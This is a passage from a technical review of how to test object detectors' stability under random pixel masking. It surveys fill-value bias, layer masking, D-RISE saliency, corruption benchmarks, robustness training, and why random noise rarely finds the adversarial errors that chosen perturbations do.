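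A local fill has the opposite weakness, since it may restore too much of what the mask is meant to hide. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) compares eight ways of colouring hidden segments. Giving each segment its own mean colour hid less from the classifier than using a single colour for all of them, and the difference grew as the segments became smaller. With one-pixel segments, this fill would change nothing. Filling a hidden pixel with the average of its neighbours doesn't use the pixel's own colour, but in clear sky the result is nearly the same. Stability under neighbour fill is therefore easy to achieve, and it is most useful alongside the result for black.

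Some fill values also favour particular models. Many networks train on photos partly covered by grey rectangles, which teaches the networks to ignore grey. The table gives the average accuracy that Balasubramanian and Feizi measured as they hid the photo in stages, from none of it to all of it, using random squares of 16 × 16 pixels.

| Network | Black fill | Grey fill |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 18.1% | 24.0% |
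| ResNet-50, trained with grey patches | 65.1% | 72.3% |
| MobileNet-v3, trained with grey patches | 27.2% | 62.1% |
| EfficientNet, trained with grey patches | 25.2% | 66.1% |

MobileNet-v3 beats EfficientNet with black fill and loses to it with grey, a real case of a ranking that depends on the fill value.

A control run that masks only pixels outside the detected boxes can narrow down the cause further, because the objects stay complete. If boxes still disappear, missing object pixels can't be the cause. Jain and colleagues did something similar with a model that lists the objects in COCO photos. They blacked out the people, sparing any region that overlapped the box of another object, and checked whether the rest of the list stayed the same. The list changed more with ResNet-50 than with a vision transformer, a type of network that can skip the hidden regions. With this control, though,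 some of the changes may reflect lost context rather than bias, since a person on a court is a real clue that the blurred object nearby is a tennis racket.

Sridhar and colleagues measure the bias by comparing how often a model predicts each class before and after masking. If $r_k$ is the share of predictions in class $k$ on clean images and $q_k$ is the share on masked ones, the shift is

$$\sum_k q_k \log\frac{q_k}{r_k}.$$

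In the paper's main example, hiding irrelevant parts of brain scans pushed a classifier towards "healthy" even when the tumour was still visible. A tester could apply the formula to a detector's boxes, but would need to add a class for "no box", because each class's share stays the same if every class loses half its boxes. Even then, a shift wouldn't prove bias, since masking might remove more bird boxes than bus boxes just because birds are smaller.

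Their remedy is to leave the classifier unchanged and train one small linear layer to correct its output scores on masked images. This often worked at least as well as retraining the whole model, while filling masked pixels with the mean gave inconsistent results. If such a small correction restores the right label, the network must have kept the information needed to identify it, which suggests that the bias is fairly superficial. However, they worked with classifiers, and a linear correction to class scores would not correct the position of a misplaced box.

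Retraining on masked photos, as Hooker and colleagues did, shows how much information the masks leave in the photos. But retraining produces a different model, so that model's stability rate doesn't apply to the detector in the app. The stability rate of a detector with a correction layer doesn't apply either, unless the app uses that layer too.

### Layer masking

Balasubramanian and Feizi propose layer masking, which needs no retraining. In ordinary masking, the fill colour enters the network's first layer and affects everything after it. Layer masking instead passes the mask through the network with the image. Before each layer, it fills masked positions near the edge of a masked region with the average of their unmasked neighbours, so that the layer doesn't respond to an artificial edge. After the layer, a position stays masked only if every input in its window was masked.

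Layer masking greatly improved the results for ResNet-50 with ordinary training. As random squares of 16 × 16 pixels were hidden, accuracy averaged 57.7% with layer masking, compared with 18.1% for black fill and 24.0% for grey. Hiding the most important squares first now reduced accuracy more than hiding random ones, as it should, with an average of 48.4%. For the three networks trained with grey patches, however, grey fill gave higher accuracy than layer masking. ResNet-50 trained this way scored 72.3% with grey fill and 60.5% with layer masking.

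Layer masking adds little when the holes are single pixels. At a masking rate of 10%, the chance that a mask covers a whole 3 × 3 window is one in a billion, so almost no position is still masked after the first layer. Only the method's first step, filling each hole with the average of its neighbours, still has much effect. A tester can do that directly to the photo, without access to the detector's internals.

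A related method for vision transformers doesn't suit scattered pixels either. These networks cut the photo into squares, often of 16 × 16 pixels, and process each as a "token". Jain and colleagues removed the tokens of the hidden regions, which greatly reduced the bias. But at a masking rate of 1%, a square of 256 pixels contains at least one masked pixel with probability $1 - 0.99^{256}$, or 92%, so removing every affected token would delete most of the photo.

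### How the test differs from D-RISE

D-RISE (Detector Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation) also runs a detector on many randomly masked copies of a photo, to find out which parts of the photo a particular box depends on. Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020) describe the method in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*. They typically start from a grid of 16 × 16 cells and keep or hide each cell with equal probability. They enlarge the grid smoothly to the size of the photo, shift it by a random amount and darken the hidden areas. They repeat this 5,000 times.

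For each masked copy, they compare the chosen box with all the candidate boxes the detector proposes. The similarity of two boxes is their IoU, times the similarity of their class probabilities, times the candidate's "objectness", a score some detectors give for whether a box contains anything at all. A candidate with values of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7 would score about 0.50. If $w_i$ is the highest similarity found under mask $M_i$, the heat map is

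$$H = \sum_i w_i M_i.$$

Areas that tended to be visible when the box survived end up with high totals.

D-RISE needs a coarse grid so that its masks hide each cell often enough to estimate the cell's effect. With 5,000 masks, it hides each of the 256 cells about 2,500 times. Masking a random 1% of pixels would hide each pixel only about 50 times, always along with thousands of others, so the effect of a single pixel would be indistinguishable from noise. A stability test doesn't have this problem because it measures the effect of whole masks, not individual pixels.

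For the same reason, a criticism of D-RISE in *Model-agnostic explainable artificial intelligence for object detection in image data* (Moradi, Yan and colleagues, 2023) does not apply to it. The paper points out that a random mask often covers relevant and irrelevant areas together, so irrelevant pixels can receive undeserved importance. The paper's method starts with large blocks and then uses smaller ones only in the areas that mattered. It needs only the detector's final boxes, whereas D-RISE needs class probabilities.

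A D-RISE map can't replace a stability rate, because a detection could depend heavily on one small area and still be very stable under random pixel masking. In one of Petsiuk and colleagues' examples, the detector relied on the Apple logo to recognise a laptop. Hiding the whole logo might remove the box, but masking 1% of the logo's pixels would leave the logo easy to recognise.

The two methods work well together because a heat map may help explain a failure that the stability test has found. On the graphics card that Petsiuk and colleagues used, 5,000 masks took about 70 seconds with YOLOv3, or 14 milliseconds each. At that speed, a stability test with 100 masks at each of six rates would take under 9 seconds per photo, and a tester could run D-RISE only on the photos that fail. The NRTK guide runs D-RISE on every altered photo, with only 150 masks, and its code contains a mistake that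 anyone who copies it would repeat. The code multiplies a mean colour of (95, 96, 93) by 255 and stores the result in eight bits, where it wraps round to (161, 160, 163), a much lighter grey. Looking at a few masked photos before starting a long run would catch a mistake like this.

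## What experiments with missing and noisy pixels have found

No published study appears to have run this masking test on phone photos. The closest experiments blackened pixels in driving scenes, added noise to standard photo collections, or hid whole regions of an image. Most measured accuracy against human labels, not stability. A few hundred black pixels barely affected some detectors, while denser noise severely degraded others.

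### Dead pixels in driving scenes

In *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*, Ceccarelli and Secci (2020) tested how simulated faults in a car's camera affect six object detectors. They altered street scenes from KITTI in 130 ways, including blur, dirt, raindrops and dead pixels, then ran each detector on 480 or 500 altered images per fault and scored how well it found cars. A box counted as correct only if its IoU with the labelled car was at least 0.7.

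Researchers simulated dead pixels by turning 1, 50, 200 or 500 scattered pixels black. The largest loss was with 500 black pixels, when the average precision of a detector built on ResNet-50 fell from 88% to 84%. Blur and raindrops did far more damage. At one level of blur, every detector scored 60% or lower, although a person could still see the cars easily. The worst of five raindrop patterns cut the ResNet-50 detector's average precision to 21%.

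A KITTI image has about 1,240 × 375 pixels, so 500 black pixels mask only 0.1% of it. A car that fills 100 × 50 pixels would lose about five of its 5,000. The result is good evidence that detectors cope with very sparse black dots, but weak evidence of how they perform when 1% or more of the pixels are masked.

A steady average precision also doesn't prove that the boxes stayed the same. Some faults raised the scores slightly. With one pattern of dirt on the lens, for example, the score of a detector called FastBox rose from 86.6% to 87.3%, which Ceccarelli and Secci attribute to small fluctuations.

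Ceccarelli and Secci also tested dead pixels in a driving simulator, where a trained model steers a car using a 384 × 160 pixel camera image. The car had 4 collisions in 150 drives with a clean camera and 5 in 150 drives with one black pixel. The evidence for 200 black pixels, or 0.33% of the image, is less clear. Ceccarelli and Secci describe the model as robust to them, but also cite the collisions in those drives as evidence that visually minor faults affect driving. The model had been trained partly on images with randomly dropped pixels, which is a similar kind of damage.

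### Denser noise

Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019) tested much heavier damage in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*. They built COCO-C by applying 15 corruptions, each at five severities, to COCO's 5,000 validation photos. They did the same for PASCAL VOC and for Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes. The corruptions fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather and digital effects. The table gives accuracy on the original photos and average accuracy across all corruptions and severities. The backbone is the part of a detector that processes the photo before other parts propose and classify boxes.

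| Collection | Detector | Backbone | Original photos | Corrupted photos | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 36.3 | 18.2 | 50% |
| COCO | Faster R-CNN | ResNeXt-101 | 41.3 | 23.4 | 57% |
| COCO | Cascade R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 40.4 | 20.1 | 50% |
| COCO | Hybrid Task Cascade | ResNeXt-101 | 50.6 | 32.7 | 65% |
| PASCAL VOC | Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 80.5 | 48.6 | 60% |
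| Cityscapes | Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 36.4 | 12.2 | 33% |

Giving Faster R-CNN the larger backbone raised its score by 5.0 points on the original photos and by 5.2 on the corrupted ones. Cascade R-CNN, which keeps the smaller backbone but refines boxes more elaborately, gained 4.1 points on the original photos and only 1.9 on the corrupted ones. Michaelis and colleagues conclude that once corruption has spoilt the backbone's encoding of the photo, better processing afterwards can't recover the lost information.

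The corruption most like pixel masking is impulse noise, which sets random colour values to their minimum or maximum. Michaelis and colleagues plot its effect without giving exact scores, but they describe it as drastic. They also compared how much each corruption changed the pixel values of the PASCAL VOC photos with how much accuracy the detector kept. The detector kept slightly more of its accuracy under larger changes, with a correlation of 0.45. With only 15 corruptions this could be chance, but the correlation would be strongly negative if the size of the change were what mattered. Impulse noise alters few pixels but breaks up the shapes around them, while fog and brightening preserve local shapes even though they alter the whole photo.

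In the benchmark's public code, impulse noise replaces 3% of the colour values at the mildest severity and 27% at the strongest. Because the code picks red, green and blue values separately, about 9% of pixels have at least one altered value even at the mildest severity. That is roughly 80 times the density of Ceccarelli and Secci's 500 dead pixels, so the two results do not really conflict.

For *KS(conf)*, a method for detecting when a classifier is receiving unfamiliar images, Sun and Lampert (2018) turned between 1% and 100% of the pixels in 100,000 photos black or white, in equal numbers, and recorded how confident five image classifiers were in their labels. With only 1% of pixels changed, most of the classifiers gave noticeably fewer confidence scores close to 1, but the scores of NASNetAlarge, the most accurate of the five, hardly changed. Lower confidence doesn't always mean a different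 label, but it could cause a detector to drop some of its boxes.

### The same noise after two kinds of resizing

Shrinking a photo by averaging should remove most of the noise from scattered black pixels, according to the calculation in the previous section. Niżeniec and colleagues measured this effect with salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels white or black. They trained five YOLO versions to find 23 kinds of workshop tool, added strong noise to full-size test photos, then shrank them in two ways. Bilinear interpolation, which most YOLO software uses by default, computes each new pixel from the four nearest original ones. Area interpolation averages all the original pixels that the new one covers.

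| Detector | mAP without noise | Noise, area interpolation | Noise, bilinear interpolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 81.1 | 79.5 | 27.7 |
| YOLOv8 | 81.2 | 78.3 | 29.4 |
| YOLOv9 | 81.8 | 78.9 | 28.5 |
| YOLOv10 | 80.1 | 75.6 | 28.0 |
| YOLO11 | 80.5 | 74.6 | 21.8 |

The resizing method made a difference of 48 to 53 points, while the best and worst detectors under the same method were never more than 8 points apart. Changing the resizing method might therefore improve the reliability of an app for noisy photos more than changing the detector would.

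These were easy photos, with tools lying on a smooth, evenly lit background, and the detectors had trained on weaker noise of the same kind. Niżeniec and colleagues also tested detectors on COCO, where they added the noise after resizing, and found that noise and strong blur were the hardest conditions. COCO photos are also more complex, so adding the noise after resizing may explain only part of the difference.

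### Scattered and connected gaps

Ceccarelli and Secci also drew black lines across their images, either one vertical line or two horizontal lines and one vertical. If the lines were one pixel wide, the set of three covered about 2,860 pixels, nearly six times as many as the 500 scattered dots. Yet no detector lost more accuracy with the lines than the ResNet-50 detector lost with the dots, so the dots did more damage per pixel in this case. But thin lines hide very little of any one car, and a solid black patch could give a different result.

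In *On Thin Ice*, Zhou, Aghakishiyeva and colleagues (2025) blacked out solid patches of images to find out what seal detectors rely on. They used 76 aerial images of 640 × 640 pixels from Glacier Bay in Alaska. Their program divided each image into small regions of similar colour and blacked out whichever region in or near the seal's box lowered the detector's confidence most. It repeated this until the confidence fell below 0.5 or it reached a step limit.

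The search removed a YOLO detector's detection in 44 of the 76 images by blacking out an average of 0.45% of the image. For Faster R-CNN, it succeeded in 40 images, blacking out an average of 0.52%. In these images, 0.45% is about 1,840 pixels, or a square 43 pixels wide. If the same number of black pixels were scattered over the whole image, a seal covering 1,840 pixels would lose only about eight of them.

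The program chose those regions for the damage they did, so the experiment doesn't show how often a randomly placed patch would stop a seal from being detected. Zhou and colleagues also report that black patches worked better than patches in the background's average colour, with success rates of 100% and 97%. The comparison doesn't show that black is more harmful, because the 100% covers only the images where the search succeeded. For Faster R-CNN, black patches removed the detection in 53% of all 76 images.

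A fairer comparison would place both kinds of gap at random. A square and scattered pixels of the same total area would then hide roughly the same share of an object on average, but that share would vary differently from one mask to the next. The table uses the earlier example of a 32-pixel-wide cup in a 640 × 640 photo, with the square that could hide it now placed at random. It assumes that the cup is also 32 pixels high and not near an edge.

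| Mask | Usual effect on the cup | Chance of hiding it completely |
|---|---|---|
| One 64 × 64 square | Misses it in 97.3% of placements | 1 in 306 |
| Scattered pixels at $p = 0.01$ | Hides about 10 of its 1,024 pixels | Practically zero |

If the detector can tolerate ten missing pixels, scattered masking will almost never make it miss the cup, while the square will occasionally hide too much of it. This is the usual reason to expect scattered gaps to do less harm. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours, so the pixels around a small hole carry most of the information it removed, whereas a large hole removes the neighbours too.

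If the detector can't cope with ten black dots, the order reverses. It then misses the cup under nearly every scattered mask, while the square covers any part of the cup in only 2.7% of placements. The dots also disturb much more of the network's early processing. They reach 8.6% of all 3 × 3 windows and about 92% of a vision transformer's tokens, while the square reaches only about 1.1% of windows and at most 1.6% of tokens.

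Scattered gaps harm detection less than contiguous gaps when lost information is the main problem, but they can harm it more when the dots themselves disrupt the detector. The impulse noise results suggest that this disruption is common at higher densities. Scattered gaps can also do more harm when objects are only a few pixels wide, because a single dot can remove an important detail.

### Which detectors and objects hold up best

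In *Robust Onion*, Pathak, Karuppasamy and colleagues (2026) tested dozens of versions of six open-vocabulary detectors. They mainly damaged the images with simulated air turbulence, motion blur and pixelation, which shrinks a photo and enlarges it again so that fine detail disappears. The table gives mAP on COCO for five of the detectors. The three GLEE models share a design but have different backbones.

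| Detector | Backbone | Original | Pixelation | Turbulence | Motion blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLEE-Lite | ResNet-50 | 55.0 | 28.4 | 14.7 | 32.5 |
| GLEE-Plus | Swin-L, a transformer | 60.4 | 41.9 | 32.9 | 44.1 |
| GLEE-Pro | EVA-02, a transformer | 62.0 | 52.8 | 32.5 | 46.3 |
| GLIP-T | Swin-T, a small transformer | 46.6 | 26.2 | 18.1 | 29.6 |
| YOLO-World XL | YOLOv8 | 47.5 | 12.6 | 14.3 | 29.9 |

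The backbone mattered most, as in the older COCO-C results. Detectors with similar backbones lost similar shares of their accuracy, even when their training data and the rest of their design differed. Pathak and colleagues found a similar pattern when they removed random pixels or added salt-and-pepper noise. Transformer backbones did better than convolutional ones, but they also tended to be larger, so the advantage may come partly from size.

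The type of damage can change the ranking of detectors. GLIP-T and YOLO-World XL are almost equally accurate on the original photos and under motion blur, but GLIP-T scores twice as high on pixelated photos. GLEE-Pro scores far higher than GLEE-Plus under pixelation but very slightly lower under turbulence.

Pathak and colleagues also found that pixelation impaired detection less for objects larger than 96 × 96 pixels than for those smaller than 32 × 32. Nearly all the detectors were very robust in photos with one labelled object. They did worse when there were more than three, and the decline levelled off at around ten. Overlap between objects made hardly any difference. Photos with a single object may show it larger, so object size could partly explain the effect of crowding.

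In ODinW-13, a group of 13 small datasets, about half of the images contain a single object and only 10% of the objects are small. In COCO, 12% of the images contain a single object and 42% of the objects are small. Under heavy pixelation, the detectors kept about 60% of their accuracy on ODinW-13, nearly twice the share they kept on COCO. The choice of test photos therefore matters, because close-ups of single objects could make a detector look much more stable than photos of busy streets would.

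The link with size may be weaker for random masking. Pixelation can erase everything that distinguishes a small object while barely affecting a large one, but random masking removes the same share of pixels from both on average. Small objects are still left with fewer pixels, so a masking test should report results for small objects separately.

### Confidence in pure noise

A classifier should become less confident as masking removes more of a photo, and four of the five that Sun and Lampert tested did. The confidence of the fifth, NASNetAlarge, fell until 60% of the pixels were black or white, and then rose again. At 100%, when nothing of the photo remained, its average confidence was higher than on real photos, and it labelled every image "window screen". A window screen is a fine mesh, so the classifier may have treated the noise as a picture of one, which would be an extreme case of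 missingness bias.

The classifiers could also be overconfident about real photos. They had never learned the class "bobcat", but were more confident overall about photos of bobcats than about photos of classes they knew. A safety check that only tests for a fall in average confidence would miss both problems.

KS(conf) avoids this by comparing the whole distribution of confidence scores. It first records the scores for a set of normal photos. For a new batch of $m$ photos, it finds the largest difference, at any score, between the share of new photos at or below that score and the share of normal ones. It raises an alarm if this difference exceeds about

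$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2m}},$$

where $\alpha$ is the accepted rate of false alarms. With 1,000 photos and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the limit is 0.051. An alarm would follow if, for example, 30% of normal photos but 36% of new ones scored 0.6 or less.

The method needs no labels, so a tester could apply it to a detector's scores before and after masking. But it can't replace comparing each photo with its masked copies. If masking raised one box's score from 0.4 to 0.8 and lowered another's from 0.8 to 0.4, the distribution of scores would be unchanged, even though at a threshold of 0.5 one box would have appeared and another disappeared.

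Sun and Lampert's classifiers must choose one of 1,000 classes for every image, even a blank one. A detector can return no boxes, so it may not make the same mistake with pure noise. Still, if a box keeps a high score under heavy masking, the score alone is weak evidence that the object is there.

### How training changes the results

The simplest way to make a detector more stable is data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training photos with the same labels. Niżeniec and colleagues expanded 439 training photos to 12,292 by adding noise, blur and changes in brightness, colour and rotation. mAP on clean photos rose from 57–64 to 80–82. However, they trained for 50 passes through each set, so the detectors with augmentation processed 28 times as many images, and some of the gain may come from this longer training.

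Augmentation with noise can also make a model worse. In *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training*, Zheng, Song and colleagues trained a network to judge which images look alike. Its score on their ranking test was 7,312 when the training images had no added noise, 6,300 with moderate noise and 5,065 with stronger noise. The noise made the original task harder during training, and the network learned it less well.

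Their alternative, stability training, uses the noisy copies only to measure how much the output changes. For an image $x$ and a noisy copy $x'$, the network minimises

$$L_0(x) + \alpha\, D\big(f(x), f(x')\big).$$

The first term is the usual error on the clean image. The second measures the distance between the two outputs, and $\alpha$ (here a weight, not a false-alarm rate) sets how much that distance counts. Without the first term, a network could reduce the loss to zero by giving every image the same output.

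Zheng and colleagues applied this to an image classifier, using random noise on every pixel, and then tested it on photos with JPEG compression.

| Training | Original photos | Moderate compression | Heavy compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.8% | 75.1% | 61.1% |
| Stability training | 77.9% | 75.7% | 67.9% |

Accuracy under heavy compression rose by 6.8 points with no loss on the original photos, even though the training used noise rather than compression. Cidon and colleagues reduced differences in predictions between phones with the same kind of penalty.

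Zheng and colleagues did not try the method on detectors, but it should be fairly easy to adapt for masking because a mask doesn't move the objects. A detector such as YOLO26 makes predictions for fixed grid cells, so the penalty could compare each cell's outputs for the original and masked photos, without matching boxes.

Michaelis and colleagues augmented the training data by repainting the photos in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, which changes the textures but mostly preserves the shapes. The table gives the results for Faster R-CNN.

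| Training photos | COCO, original | COCO, corrupted | Cityscapes, original | Cityscapes, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.3 | 18.2 | 36.4 | 12.2 |
| Repainted only | 21.5 | 14.1 | 28.5 | 14.7 |
| Both | 34.6 | 20.4 | 36.3 | 17.2 |

Training on both original and repainted photos gave the best results under corruption, and lowered accuracy by 1.7 points on COCO's original photos and by almost nothing on Cityscapes. The COCO results also show that a high relative score doesn't guarantee high accuracy. The detector trained only on repainted photos kept 66% of its accuracy under corruption, a larger share than the other two, but it was the least accurate on both original and corrupted photos.

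The benefit partly carried over to more realistic conditions. In dense simulated fog, training on both kinds of photo raised the Cityscapes score from 18.7 to 26.2. It also raised the night score of a detector trained on daytime driving scenes from 21.5 to 22.5, without lowering its daytime score.

Training a detector for one setting can also make it much less accurate in another. When Pathak and colleagues retrained all of GLIP-T on driving scenes, its score on those scenes rose from 31.4 to 66.4, but its mAP on COCO fell from 46.6 to 3.0. When they instead froze the original parameters and trained only 2.4 million new ones, the model scored 55.2 on driving scenes and 33.4 on COCO. Retesting a detector on ordinary photos after training it to withstand masking would show whether it has lost accuracy in the same way.

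### Training on the test's own masks

A detector trained on masked photos may pass a masking test by learning a method that works only for isolated dots. For example, it could replace each pixel with the median of its 3 × 3 neighbourhood. On a plain surface, the median is black only if at least five of the nine pixels are masked, which happens in about one in 80 million windows at a masking rate of 1%. This filter would remove the dots but would not help the detector recognise a blurred bicycle.

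For this reason, Michaelis and colleagues ask developers not to train on any of their 15 corruptions. They provide four others for choosing between versions of a model and reserve the 15 for the final test. They cite Robert Geirhos and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning a classifier on one kind of corruption did not improve its performance on other kinds.

That finding is not universal, since Zheng and colleagues found that training with noise did help with compression. But Shankar and colleagues found that training with artificial damage didn't help classifiers with neighbouring video frames. Researchers have to test each pair of changes to learn whether training on one helps with the other, and a test that reuses the training masks can't show this.

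The same caution applies when comparing detectors from different developers. If one was trained with random pixel dropout and the other was not, the first may score higher on a masking test without being more robust to anything else. The result is still useful for an app whose photos have missing pixels. To check whether the advantage is broader, a tester could also test both detectors on changes that neither was trained on, such as a different fill value, small connected gaps or motion blur.

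## Random changes compared with chosen ones

A detector can work correctly under thousands of random masks and still fail when someone chooses which pixels to mask, even if the number of masked pixels is the same. This difference is easiest to see in a classifier simple enough to calculate by hand.

### An example with 10,000 pixels

A linear classifier multiplies each pixel's value by a fixed weight and adds the results to get a score. Suppose 5,100 of a photo's 10,000 pixels each add 0.1 to the score and the other 4,900 each subtract 0.1. The score is 510 − 490 = 20, which is positive, so the classifier outputs "dog". Masking a pixel with black removes its contribution.

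A random mask at a rate of 2% covers about 102 of the adding pixels and 98 of the subtracting ones. Their effects almost cancel, so the score falls by only 0.4 on average, with a standard deviation of

$$0.1 \times \sqrt{10{,}000 \times 0.02 \times 0.98} = 1.4.$$

To change the answer, a mask would have to lower the score by more than 20, which is 14 standard deviations above the average drop. A random mask has less than a one in $10^{30}$ chance of doing this, so testers will not see it happen.

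Someone who knows the weights can instead mask 201 of the pixels that add to the score. This is also about 2% of the photo, but the score falls by 20.1, to −0.1, and the answer changes.

Raising the masking rate doesn't help the tester much. At rate $p$, the average score is $20(1-p)$ and the standard deviation is $10\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. At 10%, the average is still six standard deviations above zero. Not until the rate reaches 30%, or 3,000 pixels, does the classifier fail on even about one mask in 1,000. A tester who took 3,000 as the number of pixels needed to change the answer would be wrong by a factor of 15.

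An attacker can also change every pixel slightly. *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*, by Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin, gives the general rule for a linear classifier. If each pixel can move by up to $\varepsilon$, the largest possible shift in the score is the number of pixels times $\varepsilon$ times the average absolute weight. Suppose every pixel in the example has a brightness of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the weights are +0.2 and −0.2. The largest shift is then $2{,}000\,\varepsilon$, so moving each pixel by just over 0.01, or less than 3 levels on the usual scale from 0 to 255, is enough to change the answer.

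If each pixel instead moves up or down by 0.01 at random, the score typically shifts by $0.2 \times 0.01 \times \sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.2$. The chosen change shifts the score 100 times as much, a factor equal to the square root of the number of pixels.

### Why random noise rarely reaches the boundary

The same square root appears in classifiers that are not linear. A classifier's decision boundary is the set of images where its label switches from one class to another. Let $r$ be the distance from a photo to the nearest point on this boundary, and $d$ the number of values in the photo. If the boundary is flat, only the part of a step perpendicular to it brings the photo closer. A random step of length 1 is spread across $d$ directions, so that part is typically only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ long. Random noise therefore needs a length of about $r\sqrt{d}$ to reach the boundary.

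Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard prove in *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) that this also holds for curved boundaries if they curve gently enough. For a colour photo of 640 × 640 pixels, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 1,100.

Fawzi and colleagues also study partly random changes, in which the attacker receives a random set of $m$ directions and picks the most harmful combination of them. The length needed is then about $r\sqrt{d/m}$, so control over 1% of the directions reduces it to ten times the minimum length $r$. They tested this prediction on four combinations of network and photo collection, with $m$ between $d/100$ and $d/4$. The measured length was on average between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted one. They also combined faint copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" into an invisible pattern that made a network label a photo "pineapple".

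The formula for random noise doesn't apply directly to masking, because a mask moves each masked pixel towards the fill value rather than in a random direction. Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*, extend the analysis to sparse noise, which is closer to masking. In the linear example, the nearest point on the boundary is at a Euclidean distance of $20/(0.2 \times 100) = 1$. A random mask at 2% moves the photo about 7 units but almost never reaches the boundary.

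### Accurate, resistant to noise and fragile

*How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) explains how one classifier can have all three properties. In its simplest model, the images of each class fill a ball of radius 1 in $n$ dimensions. The two centres are $2\varepsilon$ apart, and the classifier's boundary is the flat surface halfway between them. If $\varepsilon$ is small, the balls overlap almost completely, so in two or three dimensions the classifier would be wrong nearly half the time.

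In high dimensions, however, nearly all of a ball's volume lies very close to any flat slice through its centre. Almost every image is therefore about $\varepsilon$ away from the boundary and on the correct side of it. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, $n$ is 10,000 and the images are spread evenly through each ball. Sutton and colleagues' bounds then imply that the classifier is wrong on fewer than 2 images in a million. Yet a chosen change of length 0.1 can flip the classifier's answer on all but about 2 images in a million, while random changes up to the same length cause at most about 3 errors in 100,000.

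They also prove a bound for a single photo. If a flat boundary is at distance $\varepsilon$ and the random changes are spread evenly through a ball of radius $\delta$ around the photo, the probability that a change flips the label is at most

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1-\frac{\varepsilon^2}{\delta^2}\right)^{n/2}.$$

For a CIFAR-10 photo, which has 3,072 values, this is less than one in $10^{27}$ when $\delta = 5\varepsilon$ and about one in 10 million when $\delta = 10\varepsilon$.

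Sutton and colleagues tested this on real networks by looking for a small harmful change to each photo. When they found one, they also tried 2,000 random changes of up to twice, five times and ten times its length. The table gives the results on test photos. For the first three collections, the networks chose between two classes, and the figures are medians over several pairs of classes. For ImageNet, the network was a ResNet-50 with 1,000 classes.

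| | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | German traffic signs | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95.8% | 99.4% | 98.5% | 70.8% |
| Photos with a harmful change | 90.0% | 53.0% | 77.0% | 94.2% |
| Of these, flipped by random changes up to twice as long | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.4% | – |
| Up to five times as long | 2.6% | 13.4% | 5.1% | – |
| Up to ten times as long | 40.6% | 57.4% | 36.1% | 2.5% |

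A photo counts as flipped if any of the 2,000 random changes altered its label, so testing only 100 changes per photo would have flipped fewer photos.

The theory explains well why random changes do less harm than chosen ones, but the networks were much less resistant to random changes than the formula suggests. If the boundary were flat, 2,000 random changes of up to ten times the length should flip at most about one CIFAR-10 photo in 5,000, but they flipped 41% of the vulnerable ones. The real boundaries may bend towards the photos, or the attack may not have found the smallest harmful change.

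### When errors in noise reveal nearby errors

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, draw what looks like the opposite conclusion, that random tests do say something about chosen changes. They add Gaussian noise, which shifts each value by a random amount from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. Suppose a share $\mu$ of the noisy copies of a photo get a wrong label. If the boundary is flat, its distance from the original photo must be

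$$r = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. For $\sigma = 0.1$ and an error rate of 1%, this gives a distance of 0.23. On a CIFAR-10 photo, such noise has a typical length of $0.1 \times \sqrt{3{,}072} = 5.54$. An error rate of 1% at a distance of 5.54 therefore implies that there is an error at 0.23, 24 times closer.

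For several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, Ford and colleagues compared the noise level that causes a 1% error rate with the distance to the nearest error a search could find. For most photos, the relationship between the two was close to what a flat boundary would predict. The small changes that fool these networks are therefore about as small as we would expect from their error rates in noise.

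They also apply a theorem that holds for any boundary shape. For any classifier with error rate $\mu$ on the noisy copies, at least half of those copies lie within $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. This guarantee covers only the noisy copies, so the conclusion about the original photo still depends on the boundary being nearly flat.

The two sets of results are compatible, as shown by the classifier with an error at a distance of 0.23. Under noise of length 5.54 it fails 1% of the time, and Sutton and colleagues' bound for random changes up to that length is about 3%. If the noise shrinks to a length of 1.16, five times the distance to the error, the failure rate drops below one in $10^{27}$. Ford and colleagues fix the amount of noise per value, so its total length grows with the number of values, whereas Sutton and colleagues fix the total length and note that their result changes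 if that length grows with the number of values.

A failure under random noise is good evidence that a much smaller change would also cause an error, but a test with no failures is weak evidence that no such change exists. If 1,000 noisy copies of a 640 × 640 photo all keep their label, the failure rate is probably below 0.3%. If the boundary is flat, the nearest error is then at least $2.75\sigma$ away. The noise has a typical length of about $1{,}109\sigma$, so the test has only ruled out errors closer than 0.25% of that length. A million copies without a failure would raise that figure to just 0.4%.

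Even when random noise produces errors, they may not be the closest ones. In one of Ford and colleagues' examples, a network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photo "miniature poodle". The formula put the nearest poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and a search found one at 0.189. But when the search allowed any wrong class, it found an error at 0.024, which the network labelled "indri", a kind of lemur.

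Studies disagree more clearly about training with noise. Ford and colleagues found that it moderately improved resistance to chosen changes. Sutton and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10, training with even large random changes barely reduced the share of vulnerable photos and greatly reduced accuracy. The results may differ partly because the two studies measured different things, since training can move the nearest error further from a photo without removing it.

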